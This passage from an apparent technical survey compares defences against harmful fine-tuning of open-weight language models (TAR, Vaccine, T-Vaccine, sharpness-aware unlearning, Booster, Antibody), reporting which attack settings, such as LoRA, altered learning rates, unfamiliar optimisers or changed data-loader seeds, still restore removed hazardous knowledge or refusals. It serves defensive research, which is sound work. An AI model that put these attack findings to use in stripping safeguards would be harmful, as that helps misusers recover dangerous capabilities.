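| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

LLMU was the most resistant of the four other unlearning methods compared, but the attacks still restored most of what it had removed. With TAR, accuracy stayed far closer to the 25% expected from guessing. The biosecurity result is the most informative of the three because the undefended model scored much higher there, so the attacker had more to recover.

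This comes with a loss of general ability. TAR lowered MMLU scores by 10.6 points on average, while LLMU and the other methods lowered them by about two points or less. Since guessing scores 25% on MMLU, the fall from 67.3% to 54.7% removes about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. By the checklist of Rosati and colleagues, that is a serious failure of stability for a model meant for general use.

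The defender can give up some tamper resistance to preserve more general knowledge. When Tamirisa and colleagues lowered the weight on the tamper-resistance loss from 4 to 1, the biosecurity model kept an MMLU score of 62.5%, and its average WMDP score after attack rose to 39.9%. The heavier weight therefore lowers the MMLU score by nearly eight points and the post-attack WMDP score by less than five.

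Some of the damage comes from the first stage, Random Mapping, which by itself lowered MMLU to 59.7% in the August experiments. A model with only the second stage scored 62.5% on MMLU but also 47.3% on biosecurity before any attack, so much of the hazardous knowledge remained.

Harmless fine-tuning still worked in the one subject that Tamirisa and colleagues tried. In August they trained the biosecurity model on economics texts for 800 steps. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, and its WMDP score stayed at 24.0%. This is some evidence, which the MLAC experiment lacked, that a model protected with TAR can still be trained.

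The TAR researchers also adapted the two earlier meta-learning defences to Llama 3. Their version of MLAC, with a capped loss, let the biosecurity score return to 50.6% after attack and lowered MMLU to 49.1%. Their version of SOPHON resisted attacks well but scored 27.2% on MMLU, which makes it useless as a language model. Both methods come from work on much smaller models and different tasks, and their inventors might have adapted them better. Still, the MLAC result fits the finding that the choice of loss matters a great deal.

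### Results on refusals

TAR did much less for refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues trained for 100 outer steps and then attacked the model with a dataset of 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They ran five attacks of ten epochs each, which comes to between roughly 170 and 340 steps. Afterwards the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. (The running text of the paper gives 61.7% for TAR, but its tables have 63.9%.)

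The defended model was also easier to misuse than the original before anyone attacked its weights, with an attack success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues say they did not prioritise this figure and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard. One candidate is Representation Rerouting, which turns the hidden states for harmful inputs away from their original directions. It had by far the lowest attack success rate before fine-tuning, at 1.4%, and the highest afterwards, at 84.8%.

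TAR also lowered the model's general quality. Its score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations on a ten-point scale, fell from 8.1 to 6.3, even though Tamirisa and colleagues had added 100 steps of ordinary instruction training to repair some of the damage.

By the end of training, the model with the refusal defence still preferred the refusal in almost every pair after a simulated attack. This success was a poor guide to how the defence performed against the test attacks. Those attacks used other data and ran for longer, and HarmBench requires the model to write its own answer to an adversarial prompt instead of ranking two given ones. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the training and test results.

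### Why the claim fell from thousands of steps to hundreds

The first version of the TAR paper, from August 2024, reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the conference version claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues also revised the end of their abstract, where they had called tamper resistance a tractable problem and now say that progress on it is possible.

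Two mistakes in the team's own pipeline led to the change. In October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in *tamper-resistance*, the project's code repository, that they had found contamination in the instruction-following part of their retain data and had trained a new biosecurity model without it. Their paper's appendix describes the other mistake, a bug in the random seed of the data loader, which feeds examples to the model.

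The seed matters because it sets the random order of the fine-tuning examples, and an attack that fails with one order may succeed with another. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that changing the seed alone could defeat TAR.

Results for the other defences suggest that the August attacks were weak for their length. RMU, an unlearning method that also pushes hidden states towards random vectors, had an average biosecurity score of 57.7% after the August attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 steps, and 64.9% after the conference version's attacks, most of which were half as long. TAR's score also rose, from 31.3% to 35.2%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks differ, but a longer attack should not recover less knowledge than a shorter one of the same kind.

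### Attacks that the training did not include

The average of 35.2% for biosecurity combines two very different sets of results. In 18 of the 26 attacks, the model stayed at or below 30%. The other eight brought it to between 43% and 68%:

- two attacks with LoRA reached 68% and 62%;
- two with a learning rate well below those in TAR's training reached 60% and 61%;
- two in which the learning rate repeatedly fell and jumped back up reached 53% and 52%;
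- two with an unfamiliar optimiser reached 43% and 44%.

All eight differ from the attacks the defender had simulated, which used full-parameter fine-tuning with one optimiser at two fixed learning rates. An attacker can keep the best of several attempts, so the relevant figure is 68%, within three points of the undefended model. The chemical and cyber models did better. The most successful attacks on them reached 38% and 36%, recovering a little over half of the difference between guessing and the original score.

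Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is sensitive to the choice of attacks in training, and they expect that future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses. They cite a fix they made during development, when an attack that combined harmless and hazardous training text defeated an early version of TAR and raised its biosecurity score to 63.9%. They added 64-step simulations of this kind of attack to the training set. In the August experiments, the score after 1,000 steps of the attack fell to 24.7%, and the average over all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%.

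The patch shows that simulating a short attack can protect against a longer one of a similar kind, and that the protection can extend to other attacks. It worked because the developers found the attack before releasing the model. After release, attackers can keep looking for a method that the training set missed. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and they recommend it as a supplement to other protections.

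## Vaccine and sharpness-aware unlearning: safe behaviour under worst-case disturbance

TAR did worst against attacks not simulated during training. Perturbation methods are meant to avoid this problem by preparing the model for any change up to a fixed size, instead of simulating an attack in detail. If a real attack changes the model by less than that, the attacker's choice of data, optimiser and learning rate should make no difference.

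### From disturbed images to disturbed weights

The idea comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to the pixels of a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the defence as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

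For each image $x$ with correct label $y$, the inner problem is to find the change $\delta$ in a set $S$ of allowed changes that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the loss stays low under that change. If it does, the loss is low under every change in $S$, so the defender has a guarantee against all of them without having to list the possible attacks, though the guarantee doesn't extend to changes outside $S$.

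Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, moved the disturbance from the inputs to the weights. They wanted models that make fewer mistakes on new data and did not have an attacker in mind. Their method, SAM, minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. They define sharpness as that highest loss minus the loss at the current weights.

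Defences against harmful fine-tuning apply the same scheme to a safety loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L_{\text{safe}}(\theta,\delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big]$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model behaves safely despite the disturbance $\delta$. Vaccine adds $\delta$ to the activations, while sharpness-aware unlearning adds it to the weights. Vaccine also has no separate retain loss.

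Nobody can find the exact worst disturbance in billions of dimensions, so both methods use a linear approximation. For a small $\delta$, the loss rises by about $\delta\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient. Among all disturbances of length $\rho$, this product is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient:

$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

Each update therefore takes two gradient computations, one to find $\delta^*$ and one to improve the weights with $\delta^*$ applied. The second treats $\delta^*$ as a constant, much as TAR's straight-through estimator treats the attacker's shift. This shortcut is better justified here than in TAR. At a true worst case, no small allowed change in $\delta$ can raise the loss to first order, so ignoring how $\delta^*$ depends on the weights introduces little error.

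### Why a flat point survives a shift

Suppose a model has one parameter and its safety loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model refuses a harmful request. The loss surface has two bowls, A and B. At the bottom of each, the loss is 0.1 and the model refuses about 90% of the time. The curvature is 400 in bowl A and 4 in bowl B. At a distance $d$ from the bottom, the loss is $0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}ad^2$, where $a$ is the curvature.

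Suppose fine-tuning shifts the parameter by 0.1. The loss rises to 2.1 in bowl A, where the model then refuses only 12% of the time, but to just 0.12 in bowl B, where it still refuses 89% of the time. Ordinary training does not favor B, because the loss is the same at the bottom of both bowls.

With a learning rate of 0.004, ordinary gradient descent settles at the bottom of either bowl, but SAM tends to leave A. SAM with $\rho = 0.1$ computes the slope at a point 0.1 further up the side, which lengthens each step in bowl A by $0.004 \times 400 \times 0.1 = 0.16$. The parameter ends up jumping between points 0.4 on either side of the bottom, where the loss is about 32, instead of settling. In bowl B, each step is only 0.0016 longer, and the parameter stays within 0.002 of the bottom.

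But a shift of 1.0 raises B's loss to 2.1, the same loss that a shift of 0.1 produced in A. Reducing the curvature a hundredfold lets the model withstand a shift ten times as long, so an attacker who can make a larger shift still succeeds.

### Vaccine: disturbing the activations

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) presents a defence for fine-tuning services, where a provider aligns a model once and then fine-tunes it for many customers whose data it cannot see in advance. It changes only the alignment stage, so a developer can also use it before releasing a model's weights.

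It starts from an observation about Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. Huang and colleagues trained the model to give safe answers, then fine-tuned it on film-review data containing different shares of harmful examples. They recorded the output of each attention layer on the safety training data before and after fine-tuning. The distance between the two sets of outputs grew with the share of harmful data, and so did the loss on the safe answers. They call this harmful embedding drift. For a single layer with weight matrix $W$ and input $x$, the reason is simple:

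$$(W+\Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

A change $\Delta W$ in the weights has the same effect on this output as adding the vector $\Delta W x$. The defender doesn't know the customer's $\Delta W$, but can add vectors to the activations during alignment and train the model to tolerate them.

Huang and colleagues conclude that drift breaks the safeguard. Their evidence is that drift and safeguard failure increase together, but this would also happen if harmful training caused each of them separately. Later probes by Cao and colleagues suggest that total drift is a crude measure, because fine-tuning affected the activations differently at different positions in the text.

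One Vaccine update has four steps:

1. The defender runs a batch of harmful requests with safe answers through the model and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's activations $e_l$.
2. Each layer $l$ receives the disturbance $\epsilon_l = \rho\,\nabla_{e_l}L \,/\, \|\nabla L(e_1,\dots,e_L)\|$. The denominator is the length of all $L$ layers' gradients joined together, so the limit $\rho$ applies to the whole model, and layers with larger gradients receive more of the disturbance.
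3. The defender runs the same batch again with these vectors added, and computes the gradient with respect to the weights.
4. The optimiser updates the weights, and the defender discards the disturbance.

Vaccine needs harmful requests and safe answers to them, but no harmful answers, whereas MLAC and TAR both train on the material they are meant to block. On Llama-2-7B, Vaccine roughly doubled the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, and used almost no extra memory.

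Vaccine first appeared in February 2024, six months before TAR, and its results show that early defences for language models were modest. In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on safe answers from BeaverTails, then fine-tuned it with LoRA for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, a mixture of harmful BeaverTails answers and film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They measured harmful scores on 500 unseen harmful requests.

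| Share of harmful data | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Harmful score, Vaccine | Task accuracy, ordinary alignment | Task accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

Vaccine lowered the harmful score by up to 9.8 points with a small loss of accuracy. It also lowered the score on two other open models, OPT-2.7B and Vicuna-7B, by 5.6 and 6.4 points when 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. But the Vaccine model already had a harmful score of 43.8% before any customer fine-tuning, so the experiment tests how well Vaccine preserves a weak safeguard. It provides little evidence about a model that starts out refusing almost everything.

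The direction of the disturbance matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced the worst-case vectors with random noise, one setting gave a harmful score of 56.0% and a task accuracy of 73.8%. A worst-case disturbance with $\rho = 2$ did better on both, at 49.0% and 93.6%.

### T-Vaccine: disturbing fewer layers

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found that Vaccine disturbs too many layers. When they disturbed roughly the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, the harmful score after the attack was 14.6%, compared with 23.75% when they disturbed all 32. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful answers, which suggests that they matter less for safety.

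T-Vaccine chooses which layers to train by the size of their gradients on harmful answers, which the defender measures at regular intervals. At each training step, it picks eight layers at random, favouring those with large gradients, and disturbs and trains only these. Unlike Vaccine, it needs harmful answers, but 200 examples were enough.

In attacks that fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on data containing 0 to 40% harmful examples, the average harmful score was 27.95% with Vaccine and 19.76% with T-Vaccine, while task accuracy stayed at about 92%. T-Vaccine also reduced memory use from 34.25 GB to 23.45 GB, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. However, its harmful score still reached 48.3% when 40% of the examples were harmful.

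The benefit also depends on the model. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, had a harmful score of 2.59% with ordinary alignment, 2.70% with Vaccine and 2.40% with T-Vaccine. This attack was too weak to show whether either defence helps on that model.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning: disturbing the weights

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies SAM during unlearning to make the deleted knowledge harder to bring back.

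Their main version builds on negative preference optimisation (NPO), which resembles the DPO loss but uses only answers that the model should avoid. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to a hazardous text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss for that text is

$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r^{\beta}\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a small positive constant. The loss falls towards zero as the text becomes less likely. Its gradient with respect to $\log r$ shrinks too, so NPO avoids the runaway steps that a negated loss can produce.

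Fan and colleagues then minimise the highest value of $\ell_f$ within a distance $\rho = 0.01$ of the weights, plus a retain loss at the undisturbed weights. To first order, the disturbed forget loss is

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|.$$

The extra term penalises steep slopes that would let a short step undo the unlearning. Its gradient is $\rho Hv$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the forget loss $\ell_f$ and $v$ is the direction of the loss's gradient. The defender can account for curvature along this steepest direction without computing $H$, because a second ordinary gradient computation, at the shifted weights, gives approximately $\nabla\ell_f + \rho Hv$.

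The disturbance in sharpness-aware unlearning also matches the attacker's aim more closely than Vaccine's does. Vaccine disturbs activations to make safe answers less likely, but the answers that replace them could be harmful or merely nonsense. A disturbance that raises the NPO loss makes the hazardous text itself more likely.

Fan and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model. They made the model unlearn biosecurity knowledge, then fine-tuned it on small samples of the unlearned text. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, averaged over five random samples.

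| Relearning attack | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, 1 epoch | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, 2 epochs | 60% | 37% |
| 20 examples, 3 epochs | 63% | 41% |
| 40 examples, 1 epoch | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, 1 epoch | 63% | 55% |

SAM helps against every attack and lowers MMLU accuracy only slightly, from 44% to 42%. Much of the benefit depends on the attacker having few examples. Three epochs on 20 examples process as much text as one epoch on 60, and without SAM both attacks raise accuracy on the unlearned material to 63%. With SAM, the repeated examples raise it to 41% and the fresh ones to 55%, and an attacker could easily collect the 40 extra examples.

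SAM helped less with RMU, the unlearning method that pushes hidden states towards random vectors. After the model relearned from 60 examples, its accuracy was 60% with SAM and 64% without. Fan and colleagues say RMU is weak because it updates only three layers, while the attacker can change all of them.

Results were also weak on another benchmark, in which models had to forget BBC news articles. The original model scored 58.3 for reproducing the articles word for word. Unlearning lowered this to zero, but relearning raised it to 56.6 with NPO alone and 51.5 with NPO and SAM.

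### Does a real attack stay inside the region?

In image recognition, the limit on $\delta$ makes sense because the attacker wants the altered picture to look the same to a person. An attacker with open weights has no comparable reason to keep the changes small. The model has to remain useful, but its weights can change a lot before it stops being so. A limit is more plausible in a fine-tuning service, where the provider sets the learning rate and the number of steps.

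A rough calculation shows how small the protected region is. The first step of Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate. If an attacker fine-tunes all seven billion weights of a model like Zephyr at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the first step covers a distance of

$$10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7\times10^{9}} \approx 0.84,$$

or 84 times the $\rho$ of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues used. Adam's step is less damaging per unit of distance than the worst-case disturbance, since it does not follow the gradient exactly. Even so, a full-parameter attack at this rate leaves the region immediately.

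The original model probably lies outside it too. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, measured how far four standard unlearning methods moved the weights of two small Llama models. The distances were 0.57 to 0.88 for the one-billion-parameter model and 0.94 to 1.51 for the three-billion-parameter model. If sharpness-aware unlearning moves Zephyr about as far, the original weights, which still hold all the hazardous knowledge, are roughly 60 to 150 times $\rho$ away from the unlearned ones.

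So the min-max guarantee cannot explain why SAM slowed relearning. More likely, the surface it flattens near the released weights stays fairly flat for some distance beyond $\rho$, as bowl B does. The objective does not ensure this, and the defender must run attacks to find out how far the effect extends.

Enlarging the region damages the model. When Huang and colleagues raised Vaccine's $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10, the harmful score after the attack fell from 54.4% to 44.2%, but task accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 89.0%. When Fan and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.1 in a test of unlearning the Harry Potter books, the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 35.5 to 23.9.

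The one-step approximation is another weakness. According to *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026), SAM's disturbance responds mainly to the size of the gradient, although flatness depends on curvature. In the one-parameter example, the gradient is zero at the exact bottom of both A and B, so the penalty $\rho\|\nabla\ell\|$ is zero in both bowls, even though one is a hundred times more curved than the other.

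Size may also be the wrong thing to limit. Across 30 unlearned models, Chen and colleagues found that how far unlearning had moved the weights only weakly predicted how much knowledge relearning restored (rank correlation $-0.36$). A stronger predictor was a measure of whether the changes fell on weights that matter more for the forgotten material than for the retained material ($-0.78$). *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with activations. Existing unlearning methods, including those with SAM, mostly change the directions in which a model's activations already vary most. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change in those directions, and much less in the others.

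Vaccine's own results are consistent with an attack pushing the model outside the region where it was trained to stay safe. Drift increases with the share of harmful data, and Vaccine's advantage over ordinary alignment shrinks from 9.8 points at a 5% share to 3.4 points at 20%. In a longer attack by Zloczower and colleagues, the StrongREJECT score of a Llama-2 model protected with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393.

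Later perturbation methods use more targeted disturbances. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) disturbs only the parameters that matter for safety. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) uses harmful data to choose the disturbance, moving the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on that data, as Booster did in 2024.

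## Booster: reducing what one harmful step can gain

Vaccine trains a model to keep refusing when its activations are disturbed, and it needs no harmful answers to do so. Its successor from the same research group, *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), instead aims to slow the attacker's progress. During alignment, it simulates one training step on harmful answers, measures how far the harmful loss falls, and trains the model so that this loss falls less.

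Huang and colleagues began by fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on either harmful answers alone or film reviews alone. Training on the harmful answers quickly lowered the harmful loss, even on examples outside the training data, and raised the harmful score. Training on the film reviews raised the harmful loss slightly and barely changed the harmful score. They concluded that steps along the harmful gradient break the safeguard. This explanation is incomplete, since some harmless data can also weaken refusals.

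### The penalty and its shortcut

Booster's objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\big[L_h(\theta) - L_h(\theta')\big], \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, $L_h$ is the harmful loss and $g$ is its gradient at $\theta$. The weights $\theta'$ are those of a model after one harmful step of length $\alpha$. The bracket is the attacker's gain from that step, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. By default $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 5.

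Because $\theta'$ depends on $\theta$, the exact gradient of the bracket contains second derivatives. Huang and colleagues leave them out and use

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\Big(\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\big[\nabla L_h(\theta) - \nabla L_h(\theta')\big]\Big).$$

Each update needs three gradient evaluations: one on safe answers, one on harmful answers, and one on the same harmful answers after the simulated step. Aligning Llama-2-7B this way took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for ordinary alignment and 1.06 for Vaccine.

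For a small step, the attacker gains about $\alpha\|g\|$, so Booster mainly penalises the size of the harmful gradient. As in sharpness-aware unlearning, the gradients at two nearby points together capture the main effect of curvature, which TAR's straight-through estimator discards. This two-gradient approximation becomes less accurate when the simulated step changes the harmful gradient by a large fraction of its size.

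### Between perturbation and meta-learning

Booster fits the definition of both a sharpness method and a meta-learning method. SAM finds the small weight change that raises a loss most, whereas Booster finds the one that lowers the harmful loss most, so its penalty measures sharpness in the downhill direction. That change is also an attack with a single inner step, and Booster's update uses the same kind of first-order approximation that Finn and colleagues tried with MAML.

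Booster's outer objective rewards a small change in the harmful loss over the simulated step, whereas MLAC and TAR reward a high harmful loss or high entropy after the attack. Huang and colleagues first tried to maximise the harmful loss after the step, but the loss exploded and the model answered every prompt by repeating a single word. Because Booster's objective uses the difference between the losses before and after the step, raising both equally does not improve it.

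As a result, a Booster model can start with a fairly low loss on harmful answers. Ordinary alignment raised this loss from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. The Booster model therefore gave each word of a harmful answer a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 2% after ordinary alignment. It still refused, probably because a refusal depends mostly on the first few words, whereas the loss averages over the whole answer.

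The penalty is also small wherever the harmful loss is flat, whether that loss is high or at its minimum. A model fully trained on harmful answers has almost no harmful gradient left, so its penalty is close to zero. Only the safety loss keeps training away from this outcome, which may explain why the harmful score after an attack was 77.2% with a very large $\lambda$ of 100, far worse than with no penalty.

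### Results against Vaccine and RepNoise

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safe and 5,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, a mixture of film reviews and harmful answers. RepNoise, the method from *Representation Noising*, pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise. The table gives harmful scores after fine-tuning.

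| Share of harmful data | Ordinary alignment | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 20.7% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 32.1% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 45.6% | 44.1% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 55.5% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

Average accuracy on the reviews was 93.0% with Booster, 92.9% with Vaccine, 92.4% with RepNoise and 90.4% with ordinary alignment. These results are stronger evidence than the original Vaccine experiment, because these models started out refusing almost everything. When 10% of the data was harmful, Booster also lowered the harmful score on two other models, from 64.3% to 11.2% on Google's open model Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B. Huang and colleagues compare Booster with TAR but give no scores for TAR.

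Booster's advantage depends on the customer's task. With school mathematics problems, the average harmful score was 11.5% for Booster and 14.5% for Vaccine. With general instructions, Booster lowered the score only from 40.7% to 36.7%. Training on such instructions may weaken refusals by itself, as Cao and colleagues found, and a penalty on harmful steps does not address that. The attack with general instructions also ran for 100 epochs instead of 20.

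Differences of a few points in harmful score may be noise. Setting either $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ to zero turns Booster into ordinary alignment, yet these two settings gave harmful scores of 27.0% and 31.8%, compared with 33.7% for ordinary alignment in the main experiment.

Poor settings had much larger effects. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gave a harmful score of 72.4%, more than twice that of ordinary alignment. Fifty harmful examples were enough to train the defence, but with 20 the score was 54.0%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings vary with the customer's task, which a provider does not know when aligning the model.

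The harmful examples in Booster's training also resembled those in the attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have not systematically tested such defences on harmful data from other sources. The datasets that Huang and colleagues used for alignment, attack and evaluation also overlap, as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Antibody*. When they repeated the film-review test with separate BeaverTails data and a 20% harmful share, Booster still lowered the harmful score from 36.3% to 14.3%, while Vaccine raised it from 36.3% to 44.2%.

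### Antibody: adding a defence during fine-tuning

Antibody keeps Booster's penalty but recalculates its weight at every step. The weight is zero when the safety gradient already reduces the penalty enough, and otherwise just large enough to make up the shortfall. When Nguyen and colleagues made the same change to Booster itself, the harmful score on a news-classification task fell from 15.9% to 9.0%.

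Antibody also trains the model to refuse after the simulated attack. For a harmful request $x$ and a generic refusal $y_r$, it adds the loss

$$-\log \pi_{\theta'}(y_r \mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\theta'}$ is the probability under the weights after the harmful step. Booster's penalty limits how much the step helps the attacker, while this term directly protects the refusal.

The third component works during the customer's fine-tuning. For each request $x_i$ and answer $y_i$ in a batch, the provider compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a refusal:

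$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

The weight $w_i$ then multiplies that example's gradient. If the model still favours refusing a harmful request, the harmful example gets a low weight. With $\tau = 1$, an example with $r = 2$ gets about 55 times the weight of one with $r = -2$. The provider does not need to label any of the customer's data, but the method can identify harmful examples only while the model still favours refusing them.

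Nguyen and colleagues added the components one at a time and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems with a 20% harmful share.

| Defence | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| With the adaptive penalty | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| With reweighting as well | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| With the refusal term as well | 1.2% | 15.1% |

An attacker with open weights would leave out the reweighting, and the refusal term is of limited use without it. Adding only this term to Booster lowered the harmful score from 9.1% to 5.3% when the customer supplied 1,000 examples, but raised it from 44.5% to 48.5% with 2,500. Nguyen and colleagues say they did not intend the term as a separate defence.

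Even in a fine-tuning service, much of the benefit may come from having any defence active during fine-tuning. Lisa, an earlier method, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples. Booster followed by Lisa gave an average harmful score of 1.8% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 1.3% for Antibody. On Gemma-2-9B the combination scored lower, at 2.7% compared with 4.7% for Antibody. Antibody also lengthens every customer's fine-tuning job, from 0.26 to 0.46 hours in the Llama-2-7B test.

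### Combining Booster with Vaccine

A defender can combine Vaccine's disturbance and Booster's penalty in one update, because the disturbance changes how the safety gradient is computed and the penalty adds a separate term. Huang and colleagues tested the combination with 500 alignment examples. The harmful score, averaged over five customer dataset sizes, was 62.1% with Vaccine, 45.1% with Booster and 41.2% with both.

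*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* revisited the idea in 2026 with a hybrid called VaccineBooster, which needs about four forward and backward passes per update. The paper's attack fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples for one epoch. The evaluation measured how often the model refused and how harmful its answers were, as rated from 0 to 1 by OpenAI's moderation tool.

The hybrid had the lowest moderation score, at 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster alone and 0.411 for Vaccine alone. Booster alone kept the most refusals, 50%, while Vaccine kept 30% and the hybrid 20%. Strengthening the activation disturbance from 0.5 to 4 lowered the hybrid's moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221. Varying $\lambda$ a thousandfold left the refusal rate between 30% and 40%. The paper tentatively attributes the safer content to Vaccine's part and the preserved refusals to Booster's.

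The evidence for this division is very weak, as the paper largely acknowledges. The test used ten harmful requests, so 50% and 20% differ by only three answers. A second run of the same hybrid refused four requests instead of two. The test also included no undefended model for comparison.

Booster's penalty may also have had almost no effect in the hybrid, which used values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1. Huang and colleagues found little benefit at 0.1 or 1, and a large one at 5. The two experiments used different training settings, so this comparison is not conclusive, but the ablation gives little evidence that the penalty preserved refusals.

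### One step against a thousand

A small gradient at the released weights limits the attacker's first step, but the gradient can grow as the attack moves away from them. Over a path of length $d$, the harmful loss can fall by as much as

$$\|g\|\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta d^2,$$

where $\beta$ is the largest curvature that the attacker meets. Booster shrinks $\|g\|$, which controls the first term. The second grows with the square of the distance.

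Suppose the harmful loss falls with an initial slope of 0.02, and the slope steepens by 0.02 per unit of distance. A step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.0021. If a defence cuts the initial slope to 0.002 and leaves the steepening unchanged, the same step lowers the loss by 0.0003, which is 86% less. Over a distance of 10, however, the loss falls by 1.02 instead of 1.20, which is only 15% less.

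A real attack soon moves the parameters further than Booster's simulated step does. The hybrid's LoRA set-up trains about 25 million parameters in Llama-2-7B. In a set-up of that size, one Adam step at the learning rate of $10^{-5}$ used in Booster's tests moves the parameters a distance of about 0.05. Two steps in the same direction would match Booster's simulated step size, $\alpha = 0.1$, and the main test attack took 2,000 steps.

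Adam also adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradients, so making all of them ten times smaller barely shortens the attacker's steps. This rescaling matters less in a fine-tuning service, where harmful examples share each batch with harmless ones, than when an attacker trains only on harmful data. After their alignment stage, Nguyen and colleagues measured smaller gradients from harmful examples than from harmless ones, so the customer's ordinary task dominated the early updates.

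Booster slowed the fall in harmful loss throughout the 2,000-step attack, so its effect extends well beyond one step. But the objective does not guarantee this, and the protection fades as training continues. With 10% harmful data, Booster's harmful score rose from 8.3% with 1,000 customer examples to 50.9% with 2,500, which also increased training from 2,000 steps to 5,000. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that more epochs or a higher learning rate sharply increased the harmful score. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, whose BECON method reuses a similar penalty, gives convergence bounds that depend on the harmful gradient at every step of the attack.

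Zloczower and colleagues tested Booster against 3,375 steps of fine-tuning on only harmful data, using four models at three learning rates each. In all twelve Booster runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the Booster model's final StrongREJECT score was within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

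## AntiDote and Patcher: training against stronger simulated attacks

Booster simulates one attack step. TAR simulates 64 but must run a new attack for every outer update. Two methods from 2026 are designed to simulate stronger attacks with less compute. AntiDote trains a second network to produce harmful weight changes directly, without fine-tuning. Patcher runs a real attack of several hundred steps and reuses the result for many updates.

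Both methods combine rehearsal with perturbation. The simulated attack changes the weights, and the defender trains the model to behave safely with that change in place. This makes AntiDote hard to classify. Zloczower and colleagues list it under bounded perturbations in their table of defences but under simulated attacks in their text.

### AntiDote: a network that generates the attack

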